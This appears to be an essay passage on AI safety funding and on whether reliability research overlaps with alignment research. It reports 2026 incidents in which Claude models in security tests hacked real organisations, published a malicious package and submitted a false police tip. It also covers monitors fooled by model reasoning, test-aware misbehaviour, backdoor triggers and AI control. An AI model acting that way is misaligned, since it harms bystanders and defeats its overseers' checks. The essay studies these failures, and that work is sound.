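Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) came next and offered about $40 million over five months, twice what NSF had planned for two years. Open Philanthropy explained that it was funding this work because it worried that AI systems might develop goals nobody gave them, and it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to this concern.

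Open Philanthropy's call listed 21 research areas, none of which concerned vehicles or robots. The first group was adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks and backdoors, and NSF would have turned away most of it. Some familiar accident problems appeared in a new form. Open Philanthropy especially wanted to find inputs that might arise in ordinary use and lead a language model agent to pursue something its developers had tried to prevent. It also wanted ways to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to show up in random tests, the same problem as in the example of the delivery robot and its 300,000 encounters.

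Open Philanthropy has also paid for academic research through intermediaries. According to its *Grant Program* page, the non-profit FAR.AI uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grants to academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. One grant supports research at Berkeley on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people.

Another funder is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, which put $10 million into 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that it will give about $20 million in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up another fund, worth over $10 million, in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

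The British government has funded research on guaranteed safety through ARIA, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately run the Alignment Project since July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. NSF's programme was open only to US institutions and did not have the word "alignment" in its title.

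| Scheme | Sum | Source of the money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 teams |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | $20 million planned | NSF, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy | 11 projects in the first round |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | About $40 million planned | Open Philanthropy | Academics, non-profits and new organisations |
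| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | The Schmidts' foundation | 27 projects |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million available | Governments, companies and philanthropies | 60 projects in the first round |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends far more in total than any of these sums. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than 17 times the planned budget of the NSF programme. Much of the new money goes to independent organisations, including the largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Academics still receive some of it, including $10 million towards an institute that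 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

### Did the money change the research?

NSF's first awards seem to have gone mostly to people who already worked on accidents. These researchers had backgrounds in control and verification, and eight of the 11 projects continued in those areas. Matni said versions of the team's idea were already "being done ad hoc all over the place", and wanted to make the process systematic. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had expected some overlap of this kind and had not minded it.

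The partnership may still have affected how much of this research took place and the standard of proof it had to meet. If the forum announcement is right that Open Philanthropy's support was essential, $5 million helped to bring about a $20 million programme. But the writer was thanking a funder and may have exaggerated, and NSF might otherwise have spent its share on similar projects under another name. The requirement to state assumptions and test the whole system influenced the research more definitely, but the call doesn't show which partner asked for it, and an NSF official with no interest in extinction risk could have written it.

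Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals is a clearer case of a funder steering research, because Open Philanthropy chose the research areas and told applicants why. It could still choose only among the proposals that researchers were willing to write.

Some of the Alignment Project's grants fund researchers to apply existing methods to alignment. Eva Silverstein of Stanford had already helped develop a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. She and Surya Ganguli, also of Stanford, will now test it on a larger scale. They will also study a question of particular interest to an alignment funder, which is whether the added predictability helps developers steer a model away from misaligned solutions.

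## AI agent incidents of 2026: accident or misalignment?

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into several organisations' computer systems and taken unintended actions on public websites. Nobody wanted this, so the incidents were accidents by the 2016 definition. Anthropic later described the most serious ones as misalignment too. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, but its reports include experiments that help show whether "accident" and "misalignment" refer to different causes.

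### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

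All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but the exercises, which an outside firm had built, were misconfigured and left the internet open. Anthropic did not tell the models which systems were off limits. It also ran them without the safeguards against hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do.

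Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After many failed attempts, it found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real and attacked it anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. The same mistake about the same company occurred in four runs of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, for its fictional target to install. Fifteen real systems installed it instead, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated.

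An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere, concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet, and broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

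### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

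On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Haiku filled in the tip form with "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes both cases.

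### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given what Anthropic had told them. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped on its own.

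By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model persists with a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

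The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. In the original run, only 1% of its actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The research model's restraint also looked less reassuring after Anthropic replayed its run many times from the point where it had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

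Anthropic considers the break-ins serious but does not think they reveal a new kind of misalignment. It found that each model pursued only the task it was given, without coordinating with other agents or trying to hide its actions. It rates the October cases as much less severe, with minimal effects on the outside world.

Some outside commentary has continued to treat the incidents as accidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he saw the same lessons in Anthropic's first disclosure (*When AI doesn't know the target is real*). After the September assessment, The Next Web still wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." That description fits the July report better than the September one,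 because Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its target was real too.

### The same incidents described twice

Anthropic did not set out the two descriptions side by side, but its findings are enough to write both for every incident.

| Model | As an accident | As misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and nobody had set limits on where to look | It knew the company was real and did not check whether it had permission |
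| Mythos 5 | The "sealed" test was open to the internet, and a package meant for a fictional target ran on bystanders' systems | It explained away signs that the internet was real and went to great lengths to finish the task |
| Research model | The target shut down, which left the model with an impossible task | It read mixed evidence in the way that let it continue |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The command for quitting failed | It almost never considered that the machines might belong to outsiders |
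| Haiku 4.5 | An open-ended exercise ran on live pages, including one where an invented entry could mislead the police | It made a false statement about a murder to complete an exercise |

The accident column contains problems from the 2016 agenda, including side effects and a shift in the environment, along with safeguards that failed. Everything in both columns can be true at once, because the accident column is mostly about the setting and the other is mostly about how the model behaved in it.

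Both kinds of cause seem to have been necessary for the break-ins. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But other models behaved differently in the same setting. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always held back. However, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours.

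Such incidents can also happen without a misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The incidents also rank differently under the two descriptions. In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 break-in had the most serious impact, because the model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it was most worried about Mythos 5. An accident investigator would reasonably start with the damage, while an alignment researcher wants to know what the behaviour implies about how the model acts elsewhere.

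The accident and misalignment explanations differ most usefully over what should have stopped the model. If a model has made an honest mistake about its situation, better information should correct it. This worked fairly well for Opus 4.7, whose mistake was about permission. In replays, it interacted with the real company's site 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The research model needed the option to quit. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

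Mythos 5, by contrast, went on acting outside the test about 45% of the time, even as stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It abandoned that route only when told outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. An honestly mistaken agent should have become more careful as the evidence grew, so "misalignment" explains part of Mythos 5's behavior that "accident" does not.

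Distribution shift may still be part of the reason, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes its models inclined to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website and excused it because the site was not real. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card. The model was right about the website, so the habit did no harm in training, but the same habit is dangerous on the real internet. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right-hand wall worked in training but failed when the coin was moved.

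The October cases are harder to judge because Anthropic gave fewer details, partly to protect the organisations involved. The police tip seems better described as an accident, because Haiku had instructions to make up tasks and carry them out on whatever page it received. Misalignment seems a better description where Claude worked around a restriction, because nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that the setting had misled it.

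### Repairs to the tests and to the models

Anthropic paused its security tests and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts by a model, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to isolate their exercises, confirm that each has a solution, and state what is off limits. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can be wrong. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

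An engineer who had never heard of alignment might have recommended all of this. Anthropic also changed how it trains models, adding more tasks that are impossible by design and reward a model only for accepting failure. It had tried early versions of these tasks on Mythos 5 but released a model trained without them. Employees found that model much more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. People who study how organisations cause accidents would recognise the pattern, in which a visible gain in usability outweighed a risk that was hard to measure.

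Describing one finding takes terms from both safety engineering and alignment. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. One that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because reading the model's reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure, since one error defeated two layers of protection, and the cause here was the model's misalignment.

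Newer models do better, although it is hard to say by how much. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake. Since it was fake, the result leaves some doubt about what they would do in a real setting.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

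The break-ins raise the question of whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

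| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 at random | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 at random | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same mistake every time, as a system with a wrong goal would, while the second has no consistent tendency.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in safety-relevant situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

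In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The team also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because harder questions call for more reasoning and difficulty could have explained the result. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this last trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right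 goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. If bias² is 1 and the variance of a single answer is 4, incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and incoherence to 0.5. But an agent that has already deleted somebody's account cannot average that action with others, which is why Hägele and colleagues expect errors to build up over long tasks.

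"The Hot Mess of AI" forecasts that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. It concludes that this makes reward hacking and badly specified goals, which are both alignment problems, relatively more important. A more capable model may learn its training objective more faithfully, which would make its errors more consistent if that objective is wrong.

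Anthropic's experiments give some support to that worry. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

### Limits of the forecast

Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a known right answer, because bias is undefined without one. They believed that none of these tasks had a seriously misspecified reward, so the results provide little evidence about misspecified rewards, the case that worries them most. They also did not study the mechanism behind rising incoherence or look for hidden goals. The models they tested are much older than those involved in the 2026 break-ins.

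A further problem is that incoherence is a share of the error and not an amount. Suppose the right outcome is that a model never attacks an outsider, and count an attack as 1 and restraint as 0. If the model attacks with probability p, its average squared error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is then

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

A rare failure therefore always counts as highly incoherent. By this rough calculation, Mythos 5's misbehavior rate of 82% in the simulated exercises gives an incoherence of 0.18, and Opus 5's rate of 31% gives 0.69. Opus 5's incoherence is higher because it misbehaves less often, which does not mean that it acts less purposefully when it does misbehave.

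The measure compares separate attempts, so it can also miss consistency within a single one. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run, and most of them served the plan to publish its package. It was pursuing a goal, so it was not a "hot mess" in the sense of acting without one. But Anthropic had assigned that goal, so Mythos 5 is also a poor example of an AI with aims of its own.

Opus 4.7's repeated mistake about the same company looks more like bias than noise, although judging this properly would require knowing how many runs avoided it. The evidence of bias is clearer for the research model, which continued the attack in 94.5% of the replays from the point where it had recognised a real company, giving an incoherence of only 0.055. The restraint that had encouraged Anthropic in July was the exception.

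## Does reliability research reduce catastrophic risk?

Andrew Critch, who wrote ARCHES with Krueger, complained that companies would do research on distribution shift anyway, and that it only brings risky products to market sooner. If either is true, a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains little from it. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten research areas for people who want to reduce existential risk. He gave out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, tied for the lowest score. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, disagreed in the comments. They differed over how companies decide when to release a product and what tests can show about a system's later behaviour.

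### Critch's reasons

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. They don't divide accident research from alignment, since preference learning, a standard alignment method, also got 1.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
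| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Companies need robust systems before they can sell AI products, so Critch expected industry to pay for this research and predicted that its neglect score would fall to 1 by 2030. Critch thought progress would mostly help companies release more AI sooner, and that researchers in the area seldom reflect on how society works, which leaves them "collectively blind" to the consequences of what they help to build. Dietterich's 2018 paper on robust human organisations was an exception, but it had only eight citations.

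The higher score for educational value comes from a problem of scale. Suppose that AI systems do something risky a million times, such as building or upgrading another AI system. Critch calculates that people must be about 99.99994% sure that each operation is safe to be even 55% sure that no disaster follows. A thousand safe trials in a controlled setting show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 operations in 1,000 go wrong, which still allows about 3,000 disasters in a million. Even that assumes the setting stays the same, and OOD research studies whether a system will stay safe as its setting changes.

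Interpretability and accountability score well because Critch thinks technical research helps most by preparing for future regulation. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible more easily if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away. The same argument seems to apply to reliability. A regulator cannot sensibly require AI agents to fail less than once in 100,000 tasks if nobody knows how to achieve or measure that, so reliability's score of 1 looks low by Critch's reasoning.

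### Two models of a release decision

Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a product as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as by releasing a product when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough.

To compare the two models, let R be a product's reliability in nines, so that four nines means one failure in 10,000 uses, and let S be its speed in points. Both start at 1 and rise by 1 each year. With a fixed bar, the company releases the product when

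R ≥ 4.

With a trade-off, it releases the product when

R + S ≥ 8.

Without further research, either rule leads to release in year 3 with R and S both at 4. Now suppose a breakthrough in robustness adds two nines at the start. The last column assumes a million uses a year and no improvement after release.

| Rule | Breakthrough | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release | Failures within five years of the start |
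|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Year 3 | Four nines | 4 | 200 |
| Fixed bar | Yes | Year 1 | Four nines | 2 | 400 |
| Trade-off | Yes | Year 2 | Five nines | 3 | 30 |

If developers release a product once it meets a fixed reliability bar, the breakthrough changes only the release date, and total failures double because people use an equally unreliable product for twice as long. If developers instead trade reliability off against speed and an earlier release, the product comes out a year earlier and is somewhat slower than it would have been, but it fails a tenth as often.

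Critch accepted Christiano's description of the fixed reliability bar. Critch thought reliability matters so much more than other qualities in real release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Critch was saying only that out-of-distribution (OOD) research does little directly for humanity's long-term fate, not that people should fear it for speeding up AI.

A company could also trade a reliability gain for speed. If its product had reached 99.999% reliability, it could remove a slow safety check and return to 99.99%. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar case, in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company but the systems they release several years later are just as risky as before. The app lets users explore a mathematical model of competition between developers. *International Races for Risky Technologies*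 (2022) examines how two states' willingness to cut corners in such a race depends on their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they lose by making their technology safer.

Krueger makes a related argument in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to release a badly misaligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes very profitable before it becomes trustworthy, an interval Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, and almost all of this harm would fall on people other than the owner.

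Whether better safety methods lead to safer products may depend on why a developer adopts them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that cares about the risk but must keep up with a rival. That developer will choose the methods that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice, so methods that sacrifice less usefulness make its systems safer. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces the risk.

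Some recent evidence favours the trade-off model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, and employees found that version much more usable. A company that cared only about reliability would not have weighed it against usability. AI agents have also failed in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

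Their finding that reliability improved only slightly in two years is harder to interpret. The leading developers' models were all at a similar level, which is roughly what a low, fixed bar would produce. But the small improvement also counts against Critch's expectation that commercial pressure would solve the problem, since companies sold much more capable agents without making them much more reliable.

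### Will a property hold after training?

Christiano's other objection would matter even if Critch were right about release dates. Developers can test during training for a property they want a system to keep, such as never copying itself to an outside computer, but they need that property to hold afterwards. Christiano wrote that finding out whether it will hold is "basically the goal of OODR research", and that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. If so, OODR research is central to alignment.

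Christiano suggested two possible reasons for disagreeing. Testing for P may be much harder than making P last, or methods that work for one property may not work for others. The second reason has some support, because standard anomaly detectors did poorly at detecting the wrong goal in CoinRun.

Critch's reply to this comment dealt only with release decisions. Critch comes closest to addressing P in a reply to another of Christiano's comments, which attributes the largest share of existential risk to causes other than a single system being misaligned with its users or creators. For example, every company's AI could faithfully serve its owner, keeping the property its developers tested for, and competition between the owners could still end in disaster. This is a good reason to study more than individual systems, but it does not show that OOD research fails to make individual systems safer.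 Christiano's point therefore still holds for people who are mainly worried about a single misaligned AI.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety problems may shrink as companies build better models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this by comparing scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the study applied Hendrycks's rule against capabilities externalities to benchmarks.

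For language models, they began with 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and put the results in a table B with one row per model. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, called the first principal component (PC₁). A model's capabilities score is its position along that component:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

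In the 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The team then measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical orders give 100% and reversed orders give −100%.

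The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. The team measured the capability of image models by their accuracy on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
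| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| PGD | Recognising images that an attacker has altered | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
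| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. They call a correlation below 40% low and, for comparison, cite a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

The choice of measure mattered as much as the subject. On the same language test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

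These results don't separate accident research from alignment. Scores on hard photographs, a classic reliability problem, rose with capability, and so did scores for pleasing answers, a common measure of alignment. Scores for resisting deliberate attacks and avoiding sycophancy did not. Critch's expectation that progress would come anyway therefore looks right for hard photographs and wrong for attacks. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) advises safety researchers to work on the problems that scale will not fix.

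A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety training could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the biology result could even change sign. adamk, a co-author, agreed that the correlations are not causal and may change, but defended them as a practical starting point. The study also left out anomaly detection and backdoors because they had no well-established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about two areas that are very important to this dispute.

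A negative correlation also does not mean that a model has become careless. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design, which GPT-2 knows too little to do.

### What later studies found

Dishonesty is one problem that scale has not fixed. On *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the Center for AI Safety's honesty test, models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% across 27 models.

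A targeted method did much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising the share of honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B on this benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. The gains were smaller on questions unlike those used to develop the method, such as questions about statistics. Honesty is an alignment goal, but keeping a model honest in unfamiliar situations is Christiano's problem of keeping P.

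Whether more capable AI agents are safer depends on which danger researchers measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Models that scored higher tended to do better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models. It weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40, though the change could be due to chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

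The results also show that such patterns can easily mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. One benchmark's main score was so easy to game that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability, positively or negatively, than to scores on other benchmarks of the same subject. Refusal benchmarks were an exception, but models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Scores were also more closely related when benchmarks used the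 same scoring method, especially when another language model graded the answers. A single "safety score" is therefore weak evidence about accidents and even weaker evidence about catastrophe.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, offers some encouragement. It concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would have.

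### A system that behaves well under test

People who think preventing catastrophe requires different methods can point to a weakness in almost all reliability testing. Testers use a system's failure rate in tests to estimate its failure rate in use, which works only if the system does not behave differently when it is being tested. Unlike a camera, a capable AI might be able to tell that it is being tested.

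Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. It always recognises real use but mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use. In 10,000 tests it would make that mistake about ten times, so testers can expect only 0.1 failures and will probably see none. If they see none, they would normally have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses, when the AI would actually fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

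Running more tests of the same kind would help very little. A more capable system might be better at recognising tests, so the problem could grow even as ordinary reliability improved. Retraining the system after each visible failure could also reward the failures that testers miss, as METR warned about reward hacking. These problems are a strong reason not to rely on average results, and research on blurred photographs does not address them.

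### Worst-case tests and monitors

Reliability research also includes worst-case testing, which looks for the conditions under which a system behaves worst rather than measuring its average performance. Mądry and colleagues did this with altered images. If a system misbehaves only when a situation looks real, testers can change the clues until the system misbehaves. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed the 2026 break-ins with different evidence about whether the internet was real. These replays were stress tests under changed conditions, which are ordinary reliability work, and they revealed behaviour that Anthropic classified as misalignment.

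Monitoring also applies to both kinds of failure. A monitor can block an agent from entering a stranger's computer whether the agent is confused or has the wrong goal. But a misaligned agent might try to fool the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand deliberate attacks. Ren and colleagues found that this kind of robustness did not improve with capability. Companies therefore will not get the part of reliability that seems most relevant to catastrophe just by training larger models.

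Redwood Research, which calls this approach AI control, also argues that it is more useful when a company is not sincerely trying, because outsiders can check whether monitoring works more easily than whether a model is aligned. One commenter on its post worried that AI agents are becoming good enough at hacking to attack the monitors.

Worst-case testing finds bad behaviour only if testers can produce whatever triggers it. A model might misbehave only when it receives a secret password that they never guess, or proof of a real event that they cannot fake. They would then have to look for the behaviour inside the model or limit what the model can do. Ordinary security engineering helps mainly with the second.

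### Evidence that could change either view

Christiano expected to be persuaded mainly by an argument about the relative size of different risks. A good history of AI releases would also help. Critch's position would be weaker if products became safer after advances in robustness, not just available sooner. Christiano's would be weaker if companies repeatedly used such advances to release products earlier at the same failure rate. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows companies weighing reliability against other qualities, but it does not show what they would have released without the research.

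It is easier to test by experiment whether reliability methods also work against catastrophic risks. Researchers could train a model to misbehave only when its inputs suggest that it is unmonitored, then have a team look for the misbehavior using tools built for ordinary failures. If the team kept succeeding as models became more capable, that should persuade people who want entirely separate methods. People who expect the methods to carry over should change their minds if such models kept passing worst-case tests and evading monitors.

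The incidents of 2026 provide only part of the evidence needed to show that reliability research reduces catastrophic risk. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, so ordinary engineering could have stopped misaligned models in those cases. Hägele and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more erratic on longer tasks. If that continues, ordinary reliability work will address more of the danger. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, so the break-ins did not test these methods against a model that conceals its actions.

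## One field or two: publication data and proposed definitions

Reliability research could reduce catastrophic risk even if reliability researchers have little contact with alignment researchers, so whether the two groups form one field is a separate question. Publication records offer some evidence, because members of a single field are likely to write papers together and publish in the same places. Several teams have analysed such records since 2020, but most wanted to measure a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and AI's other effects on society.

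### What the databases contain

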